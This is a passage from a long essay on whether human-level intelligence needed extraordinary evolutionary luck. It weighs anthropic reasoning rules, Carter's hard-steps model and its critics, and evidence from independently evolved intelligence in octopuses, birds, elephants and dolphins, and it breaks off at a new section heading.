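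Neal has a good reply on behalf of the philosopher, which supposes that a dozen intelligent plasma beings live in the atmosphere of every star and that nothing on the planets affects whether they exist. The ones in our sun discover us. Since they would have been there anyway, they can treat us as the astronomer treated the randomly chosen planet, and conclude that intelligence probably arises on planets fairly often. We and they then share what we know. It would be odd if they still regarded our existence as strong evidence while we, with the same information, regarded it as no evidence at all.

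People who accept SSA can avoid the disagreement by putting humans and star-beings in one reference class. But then their conclusion depends on how many beings live in each star, which seems irrelevant to how easily brains evolve. Alternatively, they could say that the evidence differs slightly, because the star-beings could have looked at the Earth and found nobody, whereas we could not. That answer preserves the objection from luck, but it allows two people with the same facts to disagree forever.

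Neal's reply applies only when the theories differ in how densely intelligent life fills the universe. He finds no similar defence when they differ in the size of the universe, and he thinks our intuitions about those cases are unreliable. Hard and Non-hard differ in density, so his reply can be used to defend the evolutionary argument.

### What SSA lets us learn

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with human-level minds as the reference class, our existence is no evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve, but many other facts are. Suppose you think it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% of planets with civilisations and that it evolves on all of them. Discovering that Earth's bats use sonar makes the second view a hundred times as likely as the first. Observers can exist on planets where sonar never evolved, so the selection effect doesn't guarantee that they will find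 it.

We can use the same test to identify which parts of Earth's history to be wary of as evidence. If intelligence requires an innovation, every civilisation will find it in its own past, however improbable it was. Shulman and Bostrom's list of things that might have required enormous luck includes the origin of life, complex cells, nervous systems, the layout of the solar system and the laws of physics. Innovations outside our own ancestry are safer evidence because our existence didn't depend on them.

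The timing of our appearance is also evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Shulman imagines that humans had appeared in the first 1% of the period in which Earth can support life. Such an early appearance would be very likely if intelligence evolved easily and very unlikely if it didn't, but we actually appeared about four-fifths of the way through.

Evidence of this kind usually shifts the odds by modest factors, far smaller than 10^1000. Shulman admits that under SSA the answer still depends on one's prior probability that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on this approach, intelligence could still be exceedingly hard to evolve, although the data rule out many particular ways it could have been hard.

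### Doing without either rule

Neal proposes dropping both rules and using all the evidence you have, including every memory. Under his method, called full non-indexical conditioning, you compare hypotheses by how likely each makes it that someone, somewhere, has exactly your memories. You don't need to choose a reference class or treat yourself as a random member of one.

In the coin toss, suppose each person God creates has the same tiny chance of having exactly your memories. A thousand people are then about a hundred times as likely as ten to include someone with those memories, so tails is about a hundred times as likely as heads. Once you see that your room is number 7, that becomes one of your memories. Only the person in that room could have it, and God fills that room either way, so heads and tails become equally likely. SIA gave the same answers, and when applied to evolution, this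 method also favours Non-hard enormously.

Using SIA on its own can lead to odd conclusions. Earth has about 10^21 bacteria for each human, so someone who used only SIA would become almost certain that bacteria are intelligent, because there would then be far more intelligent observers. Adding SSA cancels this effect. Neal's method avoids the problem from the start, because thinking bacteria would not make it any more likely that someone has your memories.

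The method fails in an infinite universe, however. If every possible observer exists somewhere, then someone has exactly your memories whether Hard or Non-hard is true. The likelihood ratio is again 1, and the objection from luck applies once more. Ordinary science has the same problem, because for every experiment someone somewhere will remember a misleading result. Neal proposes to ignore the problem for now, since he doubts that questions about our own neighbourhood can depend on whether the universe is infinite or just unimaginably large.

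He may be right, but his method favours the cases where it fails. Other things equal, a larger universe is more likely to contain someone with your memories, so the method gives more weight to larger universes until they are big enough to contain duplicates of you. Tomasik agrees that the method works well in small finite cases and runs into problems in a sufficiently large multiverse. He suggests that in infinite cases we might keep some conclusions, including some scientific discoveries, by treating ourselves as equally likely to be any of the observers whose experiences match ours.

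### Later work has not settled it

In Center on Long-Term Risk's model, the conclusion still depends heavily on the choice of rule. The model applies each rule to the same evidence, namely that we belong to an advanced civilisation, that we arose about 4.5 billion years into our planet's roughly 5.5 billion habitable years, and that we see no expanding aliens. Under SIA, one should be almost certain that there are many expanding civilisations in the part of the universe that our descendants could ever affect, whereas under SSA one should be about 85% confident that there are none. But someone who is sure that advanced life can arise around stars that live longer than the sun should expect such civilisations under SSA too.

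The report's third approach is to decide what to do instead of what to believe. You choose the policy that would have the best results if everyone in your position followed it. People who want the greatest total welfare then act as if SIA were true, while those who want the highest average welfare act as if SSA were. This helps someone who has a decision to make, but it gives no single answer to how lucky evolution was, and it makes the choice between SIA and SSA partly a matter of values.

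*Antropocentric Bias* argues that anthropic reasoning as a whole has no proper connection with the selection effects that statisticians study, and that it is incoherent as probability theory. A telephone poll, for example, has an ordinary selection effect because it misses people who have no telephone. Those people exist, and the pollster could visit them, but nobody can survey observers who never came into existence. If the criticism is right, the evolutionary argument loses the support of SIA and gains no other support in its place.

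Chalmers, by contrast, says in his reply to Shulman and Bostrom that he is fairly sympathetic to SIA, though luck is still one of his reasons for relying mainly on brain emulation. Someone who fully trusted SIA would not need to be so cautious about luck, but his caution seems sensible while experts are this divided.

### What biology still has to decide

How much biological evidence we need depends on which rule we accept. People who accept SIA, or Neal's method in a finite universe, can dismiss odds of one in 10^1000 without any biological evidence. They still need it to determine whether intelligence arises on one in ten planets with life or one in a hundred million, because both rates are compatible with what we see in the sky.

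People who accept SSA need much more evidence from biology. Suppose Maria gives Non-hard a 50% chance and divides the other 50% among three ways in which evolution might have been extremely hard: 20% for an improbable step before the first brains, 20% for one between the first brains and those of the cleverest animals, and 10% for one between those animals and humans. If biologists could rule out the middle possibility, her probability for Non-hard would rise to 50/80, or 62.5%. The evidence would have to come from things the selection effect doesn't guarantee, such as when the major transitions happened and whether clever animals evolved outside our line of descent.

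Under either rule, it also matters where in the history any luck occurred. If the only improbable step was the origin of life, a programmer who starts with a working computer does not have to repeat it. But the programmer might have to repeat an improbable step in the design of brains.

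## What the timing of evolution implies

The selection effect guarantees that we find intelligence in our planet's past, but it doesn't determine when that intelligence evolved. Humans arrived about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the brightening sun will probably make the planet too hot for complex life in roughly another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter used earlier estimates of these dates in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983) to argue that civilisations like ours are extremely rare.

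### A coincidence between evolution and the sun

Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and the sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion, so we appeared not far from the middle of its life. Carter found this odd because the two processes have separate causes. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, while the sun burns slowly because gravity is weak.

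Carter then considered how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, if conditions stayed favourable for as long as necessary. This could be much less than the sun's lifetime, about the same, or much more. Nobody knew enough biology to calculate it, so he left the range of possibilities very wide. If the answer is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten between a thousand years and 10^20 years, the chance that it lies near the sun's lifetime is only one or two in seventeen. He therefore set aside the case where the two times are about the same as an unlikely coincidence.

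If the average wait for intelligence to evolve were much shorter than the sun's lifetime, we would expect to find ourselves on a young Earth, and Carter found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed us so long. If it were much longer, most planets would never produce intelligence. On the rare planets that did, it would have to evolve before the star failed but would be unlikely to evolve especially early, so observers would typically arrive well into their star's life, as we did. Carter therefore concluded that the average wait is far longer than the sun's lifetime.

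The date when intelligence evolved on Earth is good evidence against a short average wait, but it hardly distinguishes an average wait of 10 billion years from one of 10^30 years. In a simple model, intelligence depends on one chance event, and the Earth is habitable for 5.6 billion years. Among planets where the event happens in time, a date near 4.5 billion years is 16 times less likely if the average wait is 1 billion years than if it is extremely long. If the average wait is 10 billion years, that date is only 17% less likely than if the wait is extremely long.

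Carter's conclusion also depends on his broad prior. Someone with a good biological reason to expect a wait of about 10 billion years could accept his dates and still think that 43% of such planets produce intelligence in time.

He had a reason to expect delays. He estimated that even a selective advantage of about 1% could bring about major changes in our lineage in less than 100,000 years. Evolution as a whole took tens of thousands of times longer than it would have if strong selection had always pushed towards a civilisation. Much of that time may have passed before the next necessary change happened to be useful.

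### Five locks in an hour

Carter's model divides the path to intelligence into easy and hard steps. Easy steps almost always happen in the time available, so Carter leaves them out. A hard step has an average waiting time longer than the planet's habitable period.

Suppose there are two hard steps, with average waits of 100 billion and 1,000 billion years. The chance that the first happens within 5.6 billion years is about 5.6%, and for the second it is about 0.56%. Multiplying these gives 0.031%, and halving the result leaves only the cases where they happen in the right order. For n hard steps with average waits τ₁ to τₙ, the general formula is:

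chance of finishing by time t ≈ tⁿ / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ)

To find when the successful planets finish, we divide this by the chance of finishing by the end of the habitable period, T. The waiting times cancel, which leaves (t/T)ⁿ, so the finishing date depends on the number of hard steps but not on how hard they are.

The spacing of the steps doesn't depend on their difficulty either. If a very unlikely event happens during the habitable period, it is about equally likely to happen at any moment in it. The dates of n hard steps are therefore like n random points on a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, each with an average length of T/(n + 1), including the piece after the last step.

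The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, explained this with a lock-picking example. You have an hour to open five locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials, each with ten numbers, so the average times to open them are 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. You will succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. When you do, the first two locks take an average of 35 seconds and 4.5 minutes, close to their usual times. The third takes 12 minutes, and the last two take about 14 minutes each, although the fifth is ten times as hard as the fourth. On average, about 14 minutes are left at the end.

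Life appeared early in Earth's history, which many people take as evidence that it starts easily. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, objects that the selection effect makes this inference unsafe. If seven hard steps had to occur within 5.6 billion years, the first would come within 400 million years on about 40% of the planets that completed them all, even if its average wait were a trillion trillion years.

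### How many hard steps there could have been

Carter originally thought the Earth would stay habitable for about another 5 billion years. Since the time left over should be about as long as the average gap between hard steps, he inferred that there had been only one or two. He suggested that these were the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development.

This surprised him, because the fossil record had led him to expect dozens. The placenta, for example, looked like another improbable advance on the way to humans. His best guess was that many such advances were improbable but unnecessary. A civilisation might just as well have arisen among animals that lay eggs.

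Climate models later reduced the estimated time remaining to about a billion years, which allows for more steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) estimated four to eight steps, preferring five if life began on Earth and six if it began on Mars.

With seven hard steps, 4.5 billion years gone and 1.1 billion left, the formula gives a chance of (4.5/5.6)⁷, or 21.6%, of finishing at least this early. We shouldn't be surprised to have that much time left, so seven steps are compatible with the date. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of steps.

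| Hard steps | Average gap, in billions of years | Chance of having at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 42% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 22% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.002% |

Fifty hard steps are very hard to reconcile with the date, while anything up to about a dozen is tolerable.

The spacing of the major transitions also seems to fit. A common list has five: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus), animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps average 0.84 billion years. I would not put much weight on this, because people drew up such lists knowing the dates, and random points on a line are usually quite uneven.

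### What this leaves for the brain

If there were few hard steps in total, few of them can have occurred in the development of brains. Suppose there were seven and the last was recent. The other six should be scattered at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years, so on average fewer than one falls in the roughly 600 million years since the first animals.

There is a less than 1% chance that any of those six steps occurred in the six or seven million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. So there was probably at most one hard step between the common ancestor and us. Hanson (1996), in a mailing-list post also called *The Great Filter*, drew a similar conclusion from his own model, which implied that human success came from a single hard step instead of a sequence of smaller ones.

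Even one extremely hard step between apes and humans is somewhat doubtful. Apes have existed for about 25 million years. Suppose they or animals like them could survive for another 1.1 billion. If an extremely hard step from ape to human occurred at some point in that whole period, it would fall in the first 25 million years only about one time in 45. An easy step would normally come that soon. But this assumes that such animals would last for a billion years, and they might well die out long before then.

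This makes artificial general intelligence look more feasible. A programmer repeating evolution, or an engineer looking for another route, would probably have to match very few strokes of luck in the design of the brain, rather than hundreds.

But the premise that human intelligence did not take extraordinary luck is false if even one step was very hard. The dates would not show how hard that step was, even if its average wait was 10^1000 years. Someone who suspects that one such step separates apes from humans can therefore accept everything in the table.

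### Estimating the waiting times

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead chose a list of transitions and estimated the average wait for each.

They assumed that each transition has a constant chance of happening per year once the previous one has happened. For every combination of average waiting times, they calculated how likely the actual dates would be among planets that complete all the transitions before becoming uninhabitable. They then used Bayes' rule to estimate how probable each combination is, given those dates. In their main example, the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life began 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes appeared 1.8 billion years ago, and sexual reproduction appeared 1.2 billion years ago.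 Intelligence appeared at about the present, a billion years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

The prior ranged from about five minutes, the time a very fast bacterium might take to divide, to 10^19 years, and gave equal weight to each factor of ten in that range. The table shows how the dates changed the probability that a planet like Earth has a reasonable chance of completing the list.

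| Transitions included | Over 1% chance, before using the dates | Over 1% chance, after using them | Over 1 in 10^12 chance, after using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

The large fall from 42% to 2.6% happens because the dates rule out very short waits. But the dates fit 10^19 years no better than 100 billion, so the result depends on the prior's upper limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by lowering that limit. With three transitions, they had to cap each average wait at about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that the planet's chance of success exceeds 10%.

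They consider such a low cap unreasonable because a transition might require an exact combination of rare events. If it needs N yes-or-no conditions to be right at once, the chance is one in 2^N, which quickly becomes tiny as N grows. This is a serious possibility for the origin of life, when there was no selection to build up a working combination gradually. It is less convincing for brains, because selection acted on them throughout their evolution. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that language might have required a particular set of genetic changes that were useless individually, but acknowledge that other researchers think it evolved gradually.

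Three of the four transitions have nothing to do with how brains work. Intelligent life could therefore be as rare as claimed even if the steps that programmers need to repeat did not depend on luck.

New biological evidence could change the result. Evidence that a transition had a second independent origin would rule out an extremely long wait for it. This has already happened with multicellular life, which seems to have evolved more than 40 times. Older fossils would matter much less, since even eukaryotes from 3 billion years ago would be compatible with an average wait of over a trillion years. Accepting SIA would also overturn the result, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede.

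Astronomers may be able to test the model too. Red dwarf stars last around a trillion years, which gives hard steps far more time, so most civilisations should live near red dwarfs if the planets there are as habitable as ours. Because we live near a yellow star, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes red dwarf systems at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) also reports that, if evolution requires hard steps, it is surprising that we orbit a yellow star, unless life cannot survive on planets that always keep the same side towards their star. If astronomers found that such planets were as habitable as ours, that would count strongly against the hard-steps model.

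### Waiting for oxygen

Carter couldn't think of a reason why evolution would have taken so long if it were easy, but geologists have proposed one. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. On this account, each transition had to wait until the Earth's surface could support it, and then happened fairly readily.

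Oxygen is their main example. The atmosphere had almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near today's level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest-altitude settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of the present level to live somewhere permanently. By this measure, the Earth was unsuitable for humans for the first 91% of its history. Eukaryotes need far less oxygen, but probably still had to wait for the first rise. Researchers still dispute how much the earliest animals needed.

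Mills and colleagues also have to explain why several of the transitions seem to have happened only once. Other lineages may have made them too and then died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic organelles by taking in bacteria around 100 million years ago, much as the ancestors of plants did more than a billion years ago. Biologists had long treated the plant event as unique. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know about them.

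A transition may also happen only once because the first organisms to make it prevent others from doing so. They may take over the available habitat, or even destroy the conditions that made the transition possible. For example, living things filled the air with oxygen, which probably made a second origin of life much harder.

All of this makes a single known case of a transition weaker evidence that the transition was improbable. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, though, and their alternative requires the environmental changes themselves to be likely. They cite models in which oxygen rises more or less inevitably once photosynthesis has evolved. If it doesn't, the transitions still depended on luck, but in geology rather than biology. They suggest looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of distant planets. If they are right, it should be common on older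 Earth-like worlds.

Their account also leaves part of Carter's coincidence unexplained. Oxygen would have taken billions of years to build up, which is again close to the time the sun allows, even though it could have taken a hundred times as long or a hundredth as long. Mills and colleagues reply that the Earth may have been slow, and that other planets might go through the same changes faster.

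Carter had already argued in 2007 that the rise of oxygen was probably a consequence of biological steps that were themselves hard. If it had purely physical causes, he argued, the period suitable for animals would be shorter, extending about a billion years before and after us, and the number of hard steps would fall back to one or two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested a version in which land vertebrates could evolve only after oxygen rose, and intelligence only after land vertebrates. This made short waits more plausible, but over 60% of the probability still fell on waits so long that intelligent life had less than one chance in 10^12 of evolving.

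The oxygen explanation makes a series of hard steps in the brain's evolution even less likely. Suppose that suitable conditions began 400 million years ago and will last another 1.1 billion years, so that we arrived 27% of the way through. If one hard step had to happen in that period, there was a 27% chance of it happening this early. The chance falls to 7% for two steps and 2% for three. A single very hard step is still consistent with this timing.

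### When steps come undone

These calculations assume a particular date for the end of complex life. Published estimates range from about 0.8 to 1.9 billion years from now, and across that range the 21.6% figure for seven hard steps falls from 32% to 8.5%. With the 5 billion years that Carter first assumed, it would be 0.5%. Better climate models could therefore considerably change estimates of the likely number of hard steps.

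The model also assumes that the chance of each step stays constant. That chance may have risen, because the number of species has grown and sexual reproduction lets useful mutations combine. If every step's chance per year grew in proportion to the age of the Earth, seven hard steps would bunch towards the end, and the 21.6% would fall to about 5%. Carter thought such refinements hardly worth making, because the dates vary so widely even with constant rates. That is fair for a rough count, but a rising rate implies fewer hard steps.

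Other kinds of luck don't affect the dates. Mills and colleagues mention "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail immediately and can't be repeated, such as whether a planet starts with the right mass. Evolution could have included a similar step. If early animals had evolved a kind of nerve cell that could never support a large brain, and that change could not be reversed, their descendants might never have developed human-level minds, however long they had. We would know only that our ancestors avoided this, and we couldn't estimate the odds of their doing so from the time left on Earth.

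The most serious problem for the claim about chimpanzees is the assumption that each step is permanent. In another post, Hanson limits his conclusion to steps that are never lost once taken, and notes that reversible steps can cluster in time. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* argues that catastrophes, too, can make unlikely transitions come faster.

Suppose an ape lineage has to undergo two very unlikely changes, and that a species with only the first usually dies out within a million years. The second change then has to follow within about a million years of the first, or the process has to start again. This makes getting both changes about 2,800 times rarer than if the first were permanent. But wherever both did occur, the survivors would find two hard steps close together in their recent past. Many human-like species have died out in the last few million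 years, so our own lineage could have passed through several hard steps since it split from the chimpanzees'.

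## Intelligence in separate animal lineages

The dates of evolution's major transitions do not show whether our ancestors' brains went through several lucky changes close together. Other clever animals provide a separate test. If getting from a simple nervous system to a brain capable of complex learning and tool use took extraordinary luck, it should have happened only once, in our own lineage. But octopuses, crows, elephants and dolphins all seem to have evolved at least some of these abilities independently.

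The evolution of intelligence in separate animal lineages is an example of convergent evolution, in which similar traits appear independently. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this evidence avoids most of the observation selection effect, because our existence didn't depend on whether intelligence evolved in the octopus lineage.

Suppose that a planet like ours has 1,000 separate lineages of animals with simple nervous systems. If only one such lineage in a million ever develops a complex brain, observers who evolve there have about a 0.1% chance of finding a second lineage that did. If one in a hundred does, they should expect to find about ten others and will almost certainly find at least one. Under SSA, with human-level minds as the reference class, finding complex brains in octopuses as well therefore raises the odds of the higher rate over the lower one by a factor of about 1,000.

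The strength of another species' intelligence as evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on which traits its last common ancestor with humans already had, because both lineages inherited those traits instead of evolving them independently.

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | What that ancestor probably had |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | A very simple nervous system |
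| Crows and ravens | 300 to 325 million years ago | A forebrain with many types of neuron that birds and mammals still share |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | The layered cortex of an early mammal |
| Dolphins and whales | Roughly 90 million years ago | The layered cortex of an early mammal |

### Octopuses

The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that also gave rise to earthworms. Octopuses nevertheless have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms.

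In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained some octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one, while untrained octopuses watched. When they later tested the watchers alone, most attacked the ball they had seen the others attack, whichever colour it was. The watchers also learned faster than the trained animals had, and still chose the same ball five days later.

Using both colours guarded against the possibility that octopuses simply preferred one of the balls. But the watchers need not have understood what the others were doing. Seeing another octopus busy with a ball may have been enough to draw their attention to it. Common octopuses also live mostly alone, so it is unclear how imitation would help them in the wild.

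The best-known evidence of tool use in octopuses is a field observation from 2009, when Julian Finn and colleagues described octopuses in Indonesia that carried halves of coconut shells and later hid in them. This looks like planning, though an inherited habit of carrying shells could produce the same behaviour.

### Crows and ravens

A captive New Caledonian crow called Betty became famous in 2002 for bending a straight piece of wire into a hook and using it to lift a small bucket of food from the bottom of a vertical tube. She did this in nine of ten trials run by researchers in Oxford. Shulman and Bostrom cite her as an example of toolmaking without training. In 2016, Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that ten of 18 wild-caught crows of the same species bent their tools when given flexible plant stems, so Betty may have been using a technique that comes naturally to her species.

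Ravens are a better test because they don't normally use tools in the wild. In a study published in 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box by dropping a stone into it. They showed the birds the box without a stone, took the box away, and later offered them a tray containing the stone and several useless objects. The ravens usually took the stone and used it when the box returned, even when they had to wait until the next day.

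The stone in this experiment had already earned the birds food many times, so they may have found it attractive for that reason alone. Johan Lind showed in 2018 that a simulated learner with no idea of the future could produce similar results. The ravens may still have been planning, but the experiment doesn't show whether they were.

According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, crows and parrots perform about as well as chimpanzees, even though their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams, compared with 400 grams for a chimpanzee's.

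### Elephants and dolphins

Joshua Plotnik and colleagues reported in 2011 that Asian elephants could cooperate to get food. Each pair faced a table that moved towards them only if both animals pulled their ends of a rope at the same time. If one pulled alone, the rope slid out. An elephant that arrived first learned to wait up to 45 seconds for its partner, and elephants rarely pulled if their partner couldn't reach the rope. One young elephant put her foot on her end of the rope while her partner did all the pulling.

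Elephants that pulled together with a partner may have understood why they needed one, or they may have learned a simpler rule about when pulling works. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that argues elephants are comparable to the great apes, partly because they can recognise themselves in a mirror. In the best-known mirror experiment, only one of three elephants passed.

Louis Herman and colleagues taught two dolphins in Hawaii simple artificial languages, one made of gestures and the other of sounds. Word order affected meaning, so swapping two signs could turn an instruction to take a surfboard to a person into one to take the person to the surfboard. The dolphins carried out many new combinations. But the research involved only two dolphins, they needed years of training, and understanding commands is a small part of what people do with language.

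Elephants and dolphins evolved from ancestors that already had mammalian brains, so their intelligence is evidence about a shorter stretch of evolution than octopus intelligence is. Even so, their intelligence makes it unlikely that a mammal had to be a primate to become clever.

### How birds and mammals build their brains

To find out whether the brain circuits that crows and people use evolved separately, which behavioural tests can't show, biologists have studied the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Most of the mammalian pallium is a layered sheet, the neocortex, while the bird pallium consists mainly of unlayered clusters of neurons. Yet both contain a similar chain of three excitatory neurons, which make the neurons they connect to more active. The first receives sensory signals through the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain. The second combines them with other signals,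 and the third sends the result out of the pallium.

The common ancestor of birds and mammals may already have had this circuit, or each group may have evolved it separately. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues tried to decide between these views by studying how the circuit develops in embryos (*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, *Science*, February 2025). Amniotes are the mammals, birds and reptiles. The researchers gave chick, mouse and gecko embryos a chemical that dividing cells take up into their DNA. This marked the neurons that formed around that time, and the team later looked at where those neurons had ended up.

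In one of the chick's two main circuits, the neurons that receive sensory signals form first, whereas in mice other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in a mouse's cortex combine signals, but the last to form in this part of the chick's brain don't join the circuit. The chick's circuit also grows from a different region of the embryo's brain, one that in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and areas for smell. Geckos have two circuits, one that forms in the same order as the mouse's and one that forms in the same order as the chick's.

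The researchers also sorted several thousand early neurons from chicks and mice by which genes were active in them. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons came overwhelmingly from one species, but this was true of none of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which damp down activity. Birds and mammals seem to have inherited their inhibitory neurons from a common ancestor but developed many of their excitatory neurons separately.

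Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits probably evolved independently, but admit that they cannot rule out a common origin. Their argument assumes that animals that inherit a circuit also inherit the way it develops. But the ancestor could already have had the circuit, and its development could have changed in descendants while natural selection preserved its function. The researchers reply that they know of no other inherited brain circuit whose development differs so much between species, and that nobody has confirmed a similar circuit in fish or amphibians. Biologists have also long disagreed about how many regions the embryonic pallium has and which ones correspond across species, according to *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*.

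A companion study, also published in *Science* in February 2025, points to more shared ancestry. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) compared gene activity in about 92,000 cells from the adult chicken pallium with gene activity in cells from mice and lizards. They too found that most types of inhibitory neuron match across species, while many excitatory neurons have diverged. But excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, also match, as do some in the mesopallium, a region of the bird's brain whose neurons resemble those in the deep layers of a mammal's cortex. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* found the same resemblance by comparing the stretches of DNA that control which genes each type of cell uses.

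This resemblance matters because part of the mesopallium helps birds recognise objects and learn complex categories, as *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* explains. Some of the neurons behind birds' more advanced abilities may therefore come from an ancestor they share with us. Similar gene activity doesn't prove this, however, since Zaremba and colleagues found two parts of the chicken's pallium that start in different regions of the embryo and become more alike as they mature.

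In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who worked on the embryo study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison is a good one because birds and bats evolved wings separately, but from forelimbs inherited from a common ancestor. Similarly, birds and mammals probably evolved their circuits separately from parts that were already partly in place.

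That conclusion is weaker than Quanta Magazine's headline, *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). Chickens and mice aren't especially clever, and the circuits in question process sensory information. Nobody has yet traced the origin of whatever lets a raven choose a tool before it needs one.

### Luck that all these animals inherited

In slides hosted by MIRI, an AI research institute, Shulman gives three ways to interpret the existence of clever animals in separate lineages. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. There may be a hard step between these animals and people. Or their common ancestor may, by extraordinary luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. In that case, observers would find clever animals all over their planet even though most planets where simple nervous systems evolved had none.

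Lineages that seem to have evolved a trait independently can share an inherited advantage. Humans, octopuses and fruit flies have very different eyes, but all of them detect light with proteins called opsins and use related genes, such as PAX6, to control how the eye develops. Their common ancestor already had both. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure gene or mechanism may have played a similar part in the evolution of intelligence.

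Inhibitory neurons are one candidate for a shared inheritance that could help explain intelligence in separate lineages. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues note that researchers have found corresponding neurons even in lampreys, jawless fish only distantly related to us. But the octopus lineage split from ours before the first vertebrates appeared, so this inheritance can't explain octopuses' abilities.

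The evolution of neurons could also have depended on luck. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, in which case they might have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. Since 2014, Leonid Moroz and others have argued that comb jellies evolved neurons separately, though other biologists dispute this. If Moroz is right, neurons are probably not so hard to evolve.

Engineers may not need the same luck, because they already have neurons to study. Computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons very well, though Shulman and Bostrom warn that the models may still leave out something important.

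### The death of the dinosaurs

The animals also shared a planet, which could have been an unusually good place for intelligence to evolve. Most kinds of planetary luck, such as having the right geology or escaping a deadly meteor, shouldn't matter to a programmer trying to build intelligence. But perhaps brains stopped growing while dinosaurs dominated the land, and grew again only after an asteroid killed most dinosaurs 66 million years ago. If so, crows, elephants and people all owe their intelligence to the same impact, which had to be large enough to remove the dinosaurs but small enough to spare the ancestors of these animals. Observers who needed such an impact to evolve would find one in their past however unlikely it was, so crows and elephants would be weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

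Recent fossil work mostly doesn't fit this suggestion, although older collections of fossil data seemed to. Timothy Rowe and colleagues reported in 2011 that brains had already grown in the earliest mammals and their close relatives, around 200 million years ago. Some small feathered dinosaurs had brains as large for their bodies as that of *Archaeopteryx*, one of the earliest known birds. The University of Cambridge's *Bird brain from the age of dinosaurs reveals roots of avian intelligence* (2024) describes a Brazilian fossil bird, about 80 million years old, that had a larger cerebrum than *Archaeopteryx*. Brains were therefore growing in several lineages before the impact.

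Ornella Bertrand and colleagues found in 2022 that after the extinction, mammals' bodies at first grew faster than their brains, so their relative brain size fell. It rose in several groups only about ten million years later. The extinction may have helped by opening up new ways of life, but it didn't produce large brains by itself. Octopus brains hardly ever fossilise, so nobody knows whether their history was similar.

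Even if dinosaurs did hold intelligence back, the obstacle would have been competition rather than brain design, so a programmer simulating evolution could leave dinosaurs out.

### Whether these brains could reach human level

An animal may behave intelligently even if natural selection could never extend its kind of brain to human level. Shulman and Bostrom compare such brains to chess programs, which beat every human at chess but contain little that would help with other tasks. If octopus intelligence is like this, its separate origin is weak evidence about how hard it is to evolve a human mind.

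Comparing ravens to chess programs seems unfair to ravens, which can choose a tool and remember where they hid food, as no chess program can. Bird brains have also grown a good deal while continuing to function. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons and found that large parrots and crows have as many in the forebrain as some monkeys with much bigger brains.

A raven has only about a tenth as many neurons in its pallium as a person has in the cortex. Nobody knows whether a bird's brain would keep improving if it grew to human size, or whether a bird could fly with a brain that large. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that evolved separately in clever birds and mammals, including a region like our prefrontal cortex and a flexible working memory, and suggests that such features may be hard to replace. Two lineages are too few to tell whether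 intelligence requires these features.

### Why only one species reached human level

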